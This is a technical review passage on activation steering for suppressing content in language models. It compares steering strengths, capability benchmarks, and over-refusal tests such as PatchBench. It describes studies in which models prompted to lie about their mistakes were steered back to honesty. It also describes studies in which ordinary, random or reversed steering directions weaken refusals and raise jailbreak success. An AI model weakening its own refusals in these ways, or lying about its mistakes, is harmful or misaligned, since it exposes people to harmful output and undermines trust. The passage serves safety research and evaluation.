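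### The trade-off curve

A developer can plot suppression against capability by measuring both at increasing steering strengths. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) did this for summaries in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers, usually with 250 texts per setting. They steered sentiment, toxicity, reading difficulty and topic using differences in mean activations, computed from 49 contrast pairs for each topic and 100 for each other property. A strength of 1 adds the difference unscaled.

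The results below are for reading difficulty, where negative strengths suppress simple language. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, scored the summaries from 0 to 1:

| Strength | Simple language | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
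| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Changing the steering strength from 0 to −1 removes most of the simple language and lowers fluency by only 0.04. A strength of −2 reduces simplicity by just 0.11 more, but lowers fluency by another 0.56. With positive steering, a strength of 0.5 already achieves the full effect. Stronger steering eventually makes the language less simple again, because broken text is hard to read.

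*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a similar curve for steering a model towards seven types of question. For five of the types, control clearly improved at first while fluency stayed high. Fluency fell at large steering strengths.

The steering strength at which quality starts to fall depends on the property and the model. In the summaries, it was about 1 for toxicity and 1.5 for sentiment, and larger models tolerated stronger steering. Izawa and colleagues found that amplifying an extreme persona, such as an evil one, made text incoherent sooner and more abruptly than suppressing it did. This is encouraging for content suppression, which mostly pushes a model towards ordinary text, though excessive suppression also damaged coherence. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) offers a theory of how strength affects the next token, but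 notes that in practice people still choose the strength by ad hoc tuning.

The curve also shows why one pair of numbers per method isn't enough to tell which of two methods is better. Suppose method A removes 60 per cent of the violence and lowers capability by 2 points, while method B removes 80 per cent and lowers it by 6. A developer could weaken B until it also removes 60 per cent, then compare the capability losses. Alternatively, the developer could set the same limit on capability loss for both methods, as in the DSAS and GAPS experiments.

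*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares short and long interventions on OLMo 3 7B. For each duration, it selects the strength that gives the most control while keeping at least 80 per cent of the unsteered capability score. Steering only the last prompt token and the start of the answer kept most of the control over harmful requests. Steering for longer added a little control but reduced the score more on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

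The four strengths in that comparison were each ten times the last, so a method that narrowly missed the 80 per cent limit had to drop to a tenth of its strength. Brief steering may also be enough for refusal, since a model that has begun with "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse, but not for violence that appears late in an answer.

### What each measure can show

A capability budget protects only the abilities that it measures, and the common measures cover different ones:

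| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge, such as MMLU | lost facts, misread questions | broken prose, repetition |
| Arithmetic, such as GSM8K | mistakes in reasoning over several steps | damage on topics close to the unwanted content |
| Perplexity | unlikely or garbled wording | fluent falsehoods, repetition |
| Judged helpfulness, such as MT-Bench | faults that a judge notices in ordinary answers | faults on subjects outside the test |
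| Over-refusal tests, such as XSTest | refusals of harmless requests | bad answers that aren't refusals |
| Coherence of long text | broken logic, drift, repetition | false statements in well-formed prose |

Perplexity needs particular care because researchers calculate it in two ways. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested whether the steered model still handles ordinary text by having it predict Wikipedia sentences. Izawa and colleagues had the original model predict the steered model's answers, to test whether those answers look normal. This second method can give a good score to an answer that keeps repeating one sentence, because repeated text is easy to predict.

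Distinct-2, one of the measures Braun and colleagues used, can detect such repetition. It divides the number of different adjacent word pairs by the total number of pairs. "The war the war the war" has five pairs but only two different ones, so it scores 0.4.

Steering can damage a model's prose without lowering its multiple-choice score, because each answer is a single letter. If steering lowers the probability of the correct letter from 0.90 to 0.40 and raises the other three to 0.20 each, the correct letter is still the most likely, so the score doesn't change. The model also never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does when writing longer text.

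Izawa and colleagues found that steering can make a model's answers incoherent with little change in its benchmark scores. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the coherence of the answers. For five of the personas, MMLU fell by no more than 0.5 per cent, even at strengths that made the answers incoherent. Perplexity didn't reliably track the loss of coherence either. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as word limits, fell only modestly, and coherence collapsed at lower strengths.

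Herbster and colleagues, by contrast, found MMLU the most sensitive of their three benchmarks, with losses of up to 16 points at their recommended settings. One likely reason is that they steered activations on both the question and answer tokens, while Izawa and colleagues steered only those on the answer tokens. The model's choice of letter depends mostly on how it has processed the question, so steering only the answer tokens may barely change the score. An unchanged MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that this kind of steering is harmless.

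### Steering only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues wanted to correct a model's behaviour in long, open-ended conversations without making it incoherent. They used malicious system prompts to make Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B either lie about their own mistakes or dismiss people in distress, then steered the models to try to restore honesty or compassion. The test is demanding because the malicious prompt stays in place for the whole conversation.

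For each behaviour, they had the model write good and bad answers to 50 training scenarios and averaged each answer's activations. A logistic regression on these averages gave a direction v, pointing towards good behaviour, and a decision boundary m. A token whose score h·v is below m looks more like part of a bad answer than a good one. They compared three edits:

- The fixed push adds the same multiple of v to every token.
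- The target method moves every token below m to a chosen score s and leaves the rest alone.
- The mirror method adds 2α(m − h·v) to the score of every token below m and leaves the rest alone. With α = 1, this reflects the token to the same distance above the boundary.

Suppose m is 0, s is 6 and the mirror method uses α = 4. A clearly bad token at −1 moves to 6 with the target method and to 7 with the mirror method. A borderline token at −0.1 also moves to 6 with the target method, but only to 0.7 with the mirror method. Neither method changes a token at 0.1.

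The researchers swept through the layers and several strengths. They kept the setting that best restored the behaviour while retaining at least 90 per cent of the coherence of a model with a good system prompt. Another open-weight model, GPT-oss-120B, judged behaviour and coherence from 0 to 100, on 112 prompts for honesty and 40 for compassion. These are the results for Llama:

| Version | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
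|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 82.2 | 81 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Fixed push | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target method | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

All three edits restored much of the good behaviour and kept the text readable. The mirror method preserved the most knowledge but restored the least honesty and compassion. A weaker fixed push might have reached the same 62 for honesty while losing fewer than 13 points, so these figures alone don't show that the mirror method is better.

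The target method's 16-point loss in the honesty test came from its boundary. The regression was fitted only to honest and dishonest answers, and on Llama the tokens of ordinary exam questions scored near or below m, so the method kept "correcting" text that was neither. The mirror method uses the same boundary but pushes borderline tokens only slightly, which probably explains its smaller loss. Neutral text caused no such problem on Qwen, where the target method stayed within about 0.6 points of the unsteered score. A developer can check for this fault in advance by counting the tokens of harmless reference text that fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

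Editing only the generated tokens kept coherence about the same but restored far less honesty. With the fixed push, the honesty score was 38 instead of 75. Editing the prompt tokens presumably weakens the malicious instruction itself. This would not help the reader who asks about revolutions, because that prompt contains no such instruction.

Some damage appeared only in longer conversations. Over ten turns with a simulated user in distress, coherence declined under the fixed push but not under the other two methods. With the fixed push, the share of four-word sequences repeated within a reply rose from about 4 per cent to 18 per cent by the ninth turn. It rose less under the target method and stayed flat under the mirror method.

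The researchers' toxicity test is their closest experiment to content suppression. They used a system prompt that instructed the model to insult the people the user mentioned. On a scale where 100 means no toxicity, Llama scored 19.6 with this prompt and 89.2 with a good one. Steering raised the score to 85.0 with the fixed push, 83.1 with the target method and 79.0 with the mirror method.

AlpacaEval measures this cost by having a judge compare the steered and unsteered models' answers to ordinary requests. A steered model that is as good as the unsteered one wins 50 per cent of the time. With the fixed push, the win rate was 37 per cent at the lowest strength and 6 per cent at the strength that gave the score of 85.0. The target method's win rate stayed between 44 and 51 per cent, and the mirror method's between 49 and 53 per cent, whatever the strength.

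The gap is large, but the paper measured toxicity with the edit at layer 26 and the win rate with the edit at layer 29. In the compassion test, strong fixed pushes badly damaged coherence beyond layer 30, so layer 29 may be an unusually bad place for them. Measuring both toxicity and the win rate at layer 26 would show how much of the 6 per cent comes from the method itself.

### Fluent text that is no longer accurate

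Coherence scores don't measure whether an answer is true. When Braun and colleagues increased the steering strength, the summaries first included made-up facts that fitted the steering, and only later began to repeat words. Sentiment steering caused more made-up facts than steering for reading difficulty, which affects style more than content.

In an unsteered summary of a news article, Llama 3.2 1B said that the airline Finnair had faced criticism on social media over its flights through Ukrainian airspace after the loss of flight MH17. With steering towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the summary said that people had praised Finnair for reassuring passengers. A perplexity score would not reveal this error. Users who suppress violence should watch for the same problem, since a model could soften a history answer by saying that prisoners were released when in fact they were shot.

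The study offers little direct evidence about suppressing toxicity by subtracting the toxicity direction, because the unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity to remove. Suppressing a topic worked better. On Llama 3.2 1B, the score for an article's main topic fell from 0.14 to 0.10 at a strength of −1 and to 0.02 at −2, a strength at which quality suffers.

A prompt lowered the topic score only to 0.13, but this wasn't a fair test of prompting because the instruction was to focus on the article's other topic, not to avoid the main one. For negative sentiment, a prompt had the same effect on this small model as steering at −1. On larger models, prompting was generally about as effective as steering, and it hardly affected summary quality at any model size.

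Steering and prompting worked best together. On Gemma 3 12B, shifting sentiment by about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 took a steering strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. At the same strength, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone did, but in the table of reading difficulty, lowering the strength from 1.5 to 0.5 reduces the damage from visible to almost none. A deployer should therefore start with a prompt and add only as much steering as is still needed.

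Braun and colleagues also tried a gate that skipped any token whose activation already lay further along the steering direction than the average positive example. On Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage but also weakened the control. They didn't raise the steering strength to restore the control, so it is unclear whether the gate improved the trade-off or merely steered less.

Comparisons with prompting differ on how much steering harms the text. *What Can We Actually Steer* reports an average coherence of 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and steered models often lost track of the user's request. Steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge. The steering average covers all trials, whereas Herbster and colleagues discarded settings with poor coherence, so the choice of steering strength probably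 explains part of the difference. Herbster and colleagues didn't test whether adding an instruction to be honest could counteract the malicious prompt.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A safety edit is most likely to spoil a model's answers to harmless requests that look harmful, but general benchmarks seldom include such requests. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a test around them in *PatchBench*. They collected 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak datasets and ran them through eight open-weight models. For each model, they kept 50 prompts that had drawn a clearly harmful and usable answer, so every item gives the steering a real failure to repair.

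Mistral Large, a commercial language model, then wrote 29 variants of each prompt. Nineteen are still harmful and differ only in wording, spelling, punctuation or language. Five keep the structure of the request but ask for something harmless, and five reuse its harmful words in a harmless question. If the original asks for five ways to silence a pistol with household materials, a variant that keeps the structure might ask for five ways to silence a door hinge, and one that reuses the words might ask why pistols are loud.

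A classifier called WildGuard decided whether each answer was a refusal. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92.6 per cent of 202 answers. Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods on Qwen 2.5 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. One method always adds a refusal vector, and CAST adds the same vector only when its gate opens. AlphaSteer uses a matrix designed to leave harmless prompts alone. AdaSteer varies the strength of refusal with the prompt and adds a second push to prevent needless refusals. These are the averages over the four models, with the change in MMLU calculated from the paper's results for each model:

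| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless variants answered | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| Refusal vector always added | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |

CAST is easily the best of the four on MMLU, but AlphaSteer and AdaSteer both refused more harmful prompts and answered more of the harmless variants. The gap between CAST's effects on MMLU and on harmless variants was widest on Llama, where it lowered MMLU by only 0.07 points but cut the share of harmless variants answered from 97.1 to 70.8 per cent. On Gemma, it lowered MMLU by 0.52 points and cut the share answered from 98.8 to 76.8 per cent.

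The MMLU result, like the personalized method's unchanged GSM8K score, is weak evidence about suppression's effect on general capability because exam questions rarely trigger steering. A harmless question that shares words or structure with a harmful request is much more likely to trigger it. Canesse and colleagues may have made this more likely by computing CAST's condition vector from unmatched Alpaca instructions, as CAST's inventors did.

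AlphaSteer loses about 10 points on MMLU with both Mistral and Gemma, more than expected from its earlier tests, possibly because a long exam prompt with five worked questions is too different from its harmless training examples.

Developers can also use the wrongly refused variants to see what to fix. On Llama, AlphaSteer refused many harmless prompts that had the structure of a harmful request but few that only contained its words. CAST had more trouble with structure on Llama and with words on Gemma. An obvious remedy is to add harmless examples of the kind a method wrongly refuses to its training or reference set, though the paper doesn't test this.

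The ranking of the methods may not carry over to other models, because the comparison tests each method at one tuned setting instead of across a range of settings. On Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, always adding the refusal vector made the model refuse 62.5 per cent of harmful prompts and answer 94.5 per cent of harmless variants. With CAST, the model answered 94.6 per cent of the harmless variants but refused only 44.6 per cent of the harmful prompts, so the gate showed no benefit on this model.

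PatchBench counts any answer to a harmless prompt as a success, even a garbled one, and counts a mild, safe answer to a harmful prompt as a failure. A developer who wants milder content instead of refusals would need to change the scoring but could keep the design. To test a violence limit, they could group a question about the executions of the French Revolution with one about how a computer executes a program and one about the causes of the Industrial Revolution. Steering should change only the first answer. Canesse and colleagues don't compare steering with prompting, so their results don't show whether a system prompt would have affected fewer answers to the harmless variants.

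### Computing time

The edit itself takes almost no time. Herbster and colleagues timed Llama-3.3-70B on four H100 graphics processors, running one conversation at a time:

| Version | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|
| No steering | 60.88 |
| Fixed push | 60.62 |
| Target method | 60.84 |
| Mirror method | 61.29 |

The differences in speed are about 1 per cent and look like measurement noise, since the unsteered model was slower than two of the steered versions. Steering added 0.3 gigabytes of memory to the 141.7 the model already used. Checking a token against the boundary takes one product with v and a comparison, at a single layer out of 80. The researchers didn't test a server handling many conversations at once. Some gates add more overhead, as CAST did in the tests by Aziz and colleagues.

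Steering can make answers slower by making them longer. In the compassion test on Llama, strong fixed pushes lengthened the average reply from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens, which nearly triples the time per answer even if each token takes no longer.

Steering takes more work before deployment than after it, because the developer has to find a layer and a strength. The best layers were 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama but 32 of 64 in Qwen, so each new model needs its own search. Herbster and colleagues suggest limiting the search to the middle layers and a small set of test prompts. They used the same range of strengths for all three behaviours.

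## Side effects on safety and the limits of the linear picture

Steering can make a model much easier to jailbreak even when the model keeps its general knowledge and still refuses plainly harmful requests. Ordinary capability tests and many safety tests miss this change. An operator who adds a hook to reduce gore probably doesn't expect it to affect how the model handles a request for a phishing email.

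### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested for this loss while steering four models to refuse less. The steered models were meant to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, but still refuse harmful ones, including those that use a jailbreak.

They tried five steering methods. To protect the proper refusals, they included harmful requests paired with refusals among the examples of good behaviour, or, in one method, removed the refusal direction from the steering direction. They then combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 tests per model. These are the results for difference in means, in per cent, with Llama Guard 2 judging whether answers were safe:

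| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | MMLU | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The last column shows that the share of jailbreaks that drew a safe answer from Llama 8B halved. Across the five methods, this share fell by 19 to 30 percentage points from a starting value of 55 per cent, which the paper's text reports as a relative loss of 35 to 55 per cent. Most developers would be fairly happy with the other figures, and the drop in Llama 8B's MMLU score was not statistically significant.

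Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activation towards the activations of harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses anything with a harm score above 2. A plain harmful request scores 5, the same request inside a jailbreak scores 2.5, and the question about the prop knife scores 2.2. If steering lowers every score by 1, the model answers the question about the knife and still refuses the plain request, which now scores 4. But it also answers the jailbreak, which now scores 1.5.

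This would also explain why the added refusals gave so little protection, since they were for plain requests, which lie far from the boundary. A plot of Qwen's activations fits this explanation, but it shows only two principal components at one layer.

Content suppression normally aims to make a model more restrictive, so these results don't apply to it directly. However, some suppression methods also make the model less restrictive in some ways. AdaSteer also steers against needless refusals, and Aziz and colleagues' gate removes the harmfulness direction from prompts it classifies as harmless. Subtracting a violence direction that partly encodes refusal would also make the model less restrictive.

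The loss also occurs outside refusals. In a second experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. This worked but made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

One remedy is to include jailbreaks when choosing the steering direction and strength, although Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new kinds of attack. Removing the refusal direction from the steering direction helped somewhat, with a loss on jailbreaks of 9 to 25 points, compared with 15 to 28 for difference in means.

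### Attack success with ordinary steering vectors

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited directions that, unlike Goyal and Daumé's, were not meant to change refusals. They used contrastive activation addition to compute vectors for behaviours such as flattery, openness and hallucination on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then measured attack success on 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates.

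Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The paper prints these figures as percentages but defines them as differences between two rates. The shifts were typically below 15 points for plain requests, but increases of more than 30 points were common with a jailbreak. In one example, steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised attack success from 4 to 42 per cent, and adding a jailbreak raised it to 80 per cent.

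Steering towards flattery or openness generally made the models more compliant, so attacks succeeded more often. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them safer, though the reason is less obvious.

Steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights lowered attack success and made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A developer who wants to suppress this hostility would subtract the vector instead. If subtracting it reverses the effect, the model would refuse less and attacks would succeed more often. Suppressing one kind of hateful content could therefore weaken the safeguards against fraud or malware.

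### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute these effects to geometry. Arditi and colleagues had found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Let r be that direction, scaled to length one, and let an activation's refusal score be its dot product with r. Adding a steering vector v changes this score unless v is at right angles to r. For example, if v has length 10 and a cosine of −0.2 with r, adding it at a strength of 1.5 lowers the score by 3, whatever behaviour v is meant to control.

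To test this, they calculated how much each vector raised or lowered attack success per unit of strength, then compared this slope with the vector's cosine with r. For Qwen 32B, the slope was about 19 points lower for each 0.1 increase in cosine. They also used projection to remove each vector's overlap with r before using it.

The table shows both tests under the jailbreak template that showed the clearest relationship. The shifts are averages over all behaviours and strengths, ignoring their sign.

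| Model | Variation in slope explained by overlap | Average shift, points | After removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91% | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88% | 12.7 | 10.2 |

In five of the six models, overlap with r predicts very well which vectors will weaken refusals, though the published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. But removing the overlap reduced the average shift in those models by only about 15 to 25 per cent across all attack settings. If overlap were the whole cause, nearly all of the shift should have disappeared.

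The two findings are compatible if refusal depends on several related directions. A vector that opposes r will tend to oppose the others too, so its cosine with r is a good predictor, but removing r leaves most of each of the others in place. The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found typically had cosines of about 0.5 with each other. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 with r keeps 87 per cent of its length after the projection (√(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87). Li and colleagues add that later layers may rebuild the part that the projection removed.

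Sampling noise probably explains a little of the remainder too. With 100 requests per setting, attack success can differ by a few points by chance, and these differences don't cancel out in an average of absolute shifts, either before or after the removal. This matters for Llama, whose average shift is 2.8 points, but hardly for Qwen 14B.

A developer should do a quick check of the cosine between r and the edit as applied, which is −v when v is subtracted. A clearly negative value is a good reason to look for another direction.

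### Random directions and harmless features

A cosine near zero does not guarantee that steering is safe. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models in random directions and gave them 100 harmful requests. Without steering, the models complied with none of them. With random steering, they complied with between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt, according to the paper's abstract.

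For Llama 3.1 8B the average was 4.6 per cent, at a steering strength that lowered its MMLU score by less than 1 per cent. Another model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe, so garbled text doesn't inflate the figure. When people checked 100 answers the judge had called harmful, they agreed with it on 94.

The failures varied by category. Llama complied with 13 per cent of requests involving fraud or deception but only 0.1 per cent of those for sexual content. A developer who tested only the category they were trying to suppress could easily miss failures in the others.

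Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, and again the average compliance rate was 4.6 per cent. Of these features, 817 made the model comply with at least one of the 100 requests, and 353 with at least five. The most damaging features had harmless-sounding descriptions, such as "brand identity" or verbs expressing possibility. A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

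Even the worst feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and success on one kind of request did not reliably predict success on another, which makes screening difficult. A direction that causes failures on 5 per cent of harmful requests would pass a test of ten randomly chosen requests 60 per cent of the time. A developer would need to test 59 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

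These features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. The average cosine for the 30 most damaging was 0.027, compared with typically about ±0.016 for two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Small cosines could still matter with a push as strong as this one, but the signs don't fit that explanation. The feature that worked on 35 requests had a cosine of +0.005, so if anything it pushed the model very slightly towards refusing.

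Overlap therefore seems to be one of several causes. It predicts the effects of Li and colleagues' behaviour vectors, but strong enough steering can disturb refusal without it, probably by interfering with the nonlinear steps the model uses to recognise a harmful request. In the layer tests on Llama, steering did much less damage in the late layers than in the early and middle ones, which is inconvenient because developers usually choose middle layers for content steering.

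The size of the push also matters. Korznikov and colleagues added a vector about three-quarters as long as Llama's average activation to nearly every token. A cap on violence normally removes far less, and only where the score is high, so I expect it to do less harm, but the experiments with fixed pushes don't test that.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) describes another way steering can weaken refusals. Its vectors came from harmless data and were meant to make models more compliant or make them answer in JSON, a text format for structured data, but they also substantially increased the success of jailbreaks. The paper found that steering made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the model's internal representations of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones. The first effect makes sense for JSON, since a JSON answer starts with a bracket rather than a word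 like "Sorry".

These are all accidents, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can also deliberately switch off or reverse a suppression edit. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* warns that reversing the sign of a safety direction may increase unsafe behaviour.

### One direction for four tasks

Steering would be more predictable if each direction had one meaning. Increasing the steering strength would then produce more of the same effect, and adding two directions would produce both effects. Developers assume that effects scale this way when they give users a slider for violence, and that effects add when they combine edits for several content categories.

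*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents two counterexamples to the linear picture. Hewitt found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third one.

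If a violence direction behaved like this, moving the slider from half to full might make the answer sarcastic or turn it into verse without further reducing the violence. Combining the violence edit with one for politics could likewise produce an effect that neither has alone.

Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors with these odd properties, whereas developers usually average the differences between examples. Hewitt anticipates the objection that this makes the counterexamples unnatural, but sees no reason to regard averages as more natural. An average of activations in thousands of dimensions is strange too, and vectors found by gradient descent often steer better. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the difference matters should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

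I think Hewitt is right about the hypothesis, but the experiments don't show how often the problem arises in practice. They prove that a model's later layers can respond to different multiples of one direction as if they were unrelated instructions, but not that the average of 200 matched pairs about violence is likely to have this effect. The summaries that Braun and colleagues steered suggest a more ordinary pattern, in which the intended effect grows and levels off before the text breaks down.

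Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear. The dispute is over whether developers should assume so before testing the direction they plan to use.

### Safety and usefulness in the same directions

Some defences also assume that safety has its own directions, which a developer could protect or edit without affecting anything else. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most of their experiments concern weight changes during fine-tuning, so the results apply to steering only indirectly.

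Researchers extracted the main directions of the weight change that alignment training produces. Earlier work had treated these directions as a safety subspace. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions. This made both kinds of training more effective than keeping the part along random directions did. The supposed safety directions seem to be ones in which any change has a large effect on behaviour.

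Next, the researchers trained on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful material and removed the part of the resulting change along the safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, and mathematical ability fell faster than when they removed random directions. If the safety directions were specific to safety, removing them should have affected the two differently.

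They report a similar result for activations, where harmful and helpful prompts occupied overlapping regions. This can be consistent with the accuracy of the probes described earlier, because two sets of activations can vary along the same directions and still be easy to tell apart.

Suppose harmful prompts have activations (x, 1) and harmless ones (x, −1), with x ranging from −10 to 10 in both sets. Nearly all the variation in each set is along x. Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap measure compares the sets' main directions of variation, so it would find complete overlap here, even though the second entry separates the sets perfectly. A high value therefore doesn't rule out a working gate.

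The results are evidence against the idea that a developer could find a "safety part" of the model and edit around it. They are weaker evidence that suppression always reduces usefulness as much as it improves safety, because AlphaSteer and the cap on the Assistant Axis both reduced harmful answers substantially with much smaller losses on ordinary tasks.

### Directions that follow the answer label

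Even if a concept has a direction, the developer may have found a different one. The sentence-pair vector, for example, mostly captured a preference for one answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* attributes this to the model's mistakes, which were concentrated on one answer.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. A model judges 100 pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and gets 90 right. It also judges 100 pairs where the second contradicts the first and gets only 40 right. A developer then subtracts the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones:

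| Set | "Follows" | "Contradicts" | Share of "follows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 60 | 14% |

The difference in means therefore contains 0.55 times the difference between the two labels, plus whatever distinguishes good reasoning from bad. If the label affects the activation much more than the quality of the reasoning does, the vector mostly captures the label difference. Adding it makes the model say "follows" more often, which would count as an improvement on a test consisting mainly of such pairs.

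The paper checks for the problem by trying the vector on a different rule of inference, where a real improvement in reasoning should carry over and a preference for one label shouldn't. It also describes three possible remedies:

- balance the right and wrong answers so that each set contains the same mix of labels
- remove from the vector the directions that directly raise the probability of particular output words
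- swap the labels in some of the examples, so that they no longer go with the meaning

In the table above, using equal numbers of each label in both sets would reduce the 0.55 to zero.

Labels are only one such artefact. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which constructs contrasting prompts automatically, lists length, grammar, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as other ways two sets of prompts can differ. A good equivalent of the transfer test for content suppression would be to compute a violence direction from passages about war and try it on crime stories and sports reports.

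### What steering needs from the linear picture

Steering may still work, since it needs only the weak version of the hypothesis. The edit only has to reduce violence in the kinds of text users request, when applied at the chosen layer and strength.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect small edits to behave better than large ones. Let f(h) be any smooth score that the later layers compute from the activation h, such as the log-probability of a violent word. For a small strength c,

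f(h − cv) ≈ f(h) − c(v·∇f(h))

where ∇f(h) lists how quickly the score changes with each entry of h. The edit is approximately linear in c even though the model isn't linear. The leading error in this approximation grows with c², so doubling the strength doubles the intended effect but quadruples the error. The gradient also depends on h, which is why the same edit can work on one prompt and backfire on another.

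This defence of steering makes testing more important. Developers who don't assume the strong hypothesis can't measure a direction once and predict its effect at other strengths and in other combinations, so they have to test what they intend to deploy. Hewitt similarly advises expecting the network to respond to any intervention in a complex way and concentrating on strong evaluations.

When users choose their own limits, the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten content categories that users can switch on or off give 1,024 possible profiles. If each category can be off or set to one of three strengths, there are more than a million (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). An operator can't test them all but could test the categories in pairs, since there are only 45 pairs, or 405 settings at three strengths each. Offering fewer strengths also makes testing more manageable.

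For each setting, the operator should compare the steered and unsteered models on harmful requests from every category, both plain and inside jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks should be of kinds not used to tune the edit. Steering in a random direction at the same strength is a useful control. If it weakens refusals just as much, choosing a better direction probably won't help, and the operator should reduce the strength or edit fewer tokens.

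### Diffusion and tool-calling models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that write one token after another. Masked diffusion models instead start with an answer of blanks and fill them in over several steps, processing the whole answer at once. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested whether steering also works on three of these models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, using refusal as the example.

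Steering diffusion models along a single direction greatly changed how often they refused, as it does in ordinary chat models. Unlike in ordinary models, the researchers could find effective directions in tokens that come before the user's request. Those tokens can contain information about the request because every token in a diffusion model can receive information from all the others, whereas a token in an ordinary model receives it only from earlier ones.

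In the diffusion model, the edit mattered most in the early steps and in the middle-to-late layers. This could be a problem for the reader who asks about revolutions. In an ordinary model, a cap need not take effect until the account reaches the executions. If violence works like refusal, a diffusion model may determine much of the violent content in the first few steps, when there is hardly any text to score. The experiments changed only refusals, so this still needs to be tested on violent content.

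The refusal direction transferred well between English and Chinese in a model trained on both, but it did not transfer reliably from LLaDA to Llama 3 8B, an ordinary model of the same size. A developer who changes to a different kind of model should expect to compute new directions. The direction also may not transfer as well to low-resource languages, since English and Chinese both have plenty of training data.

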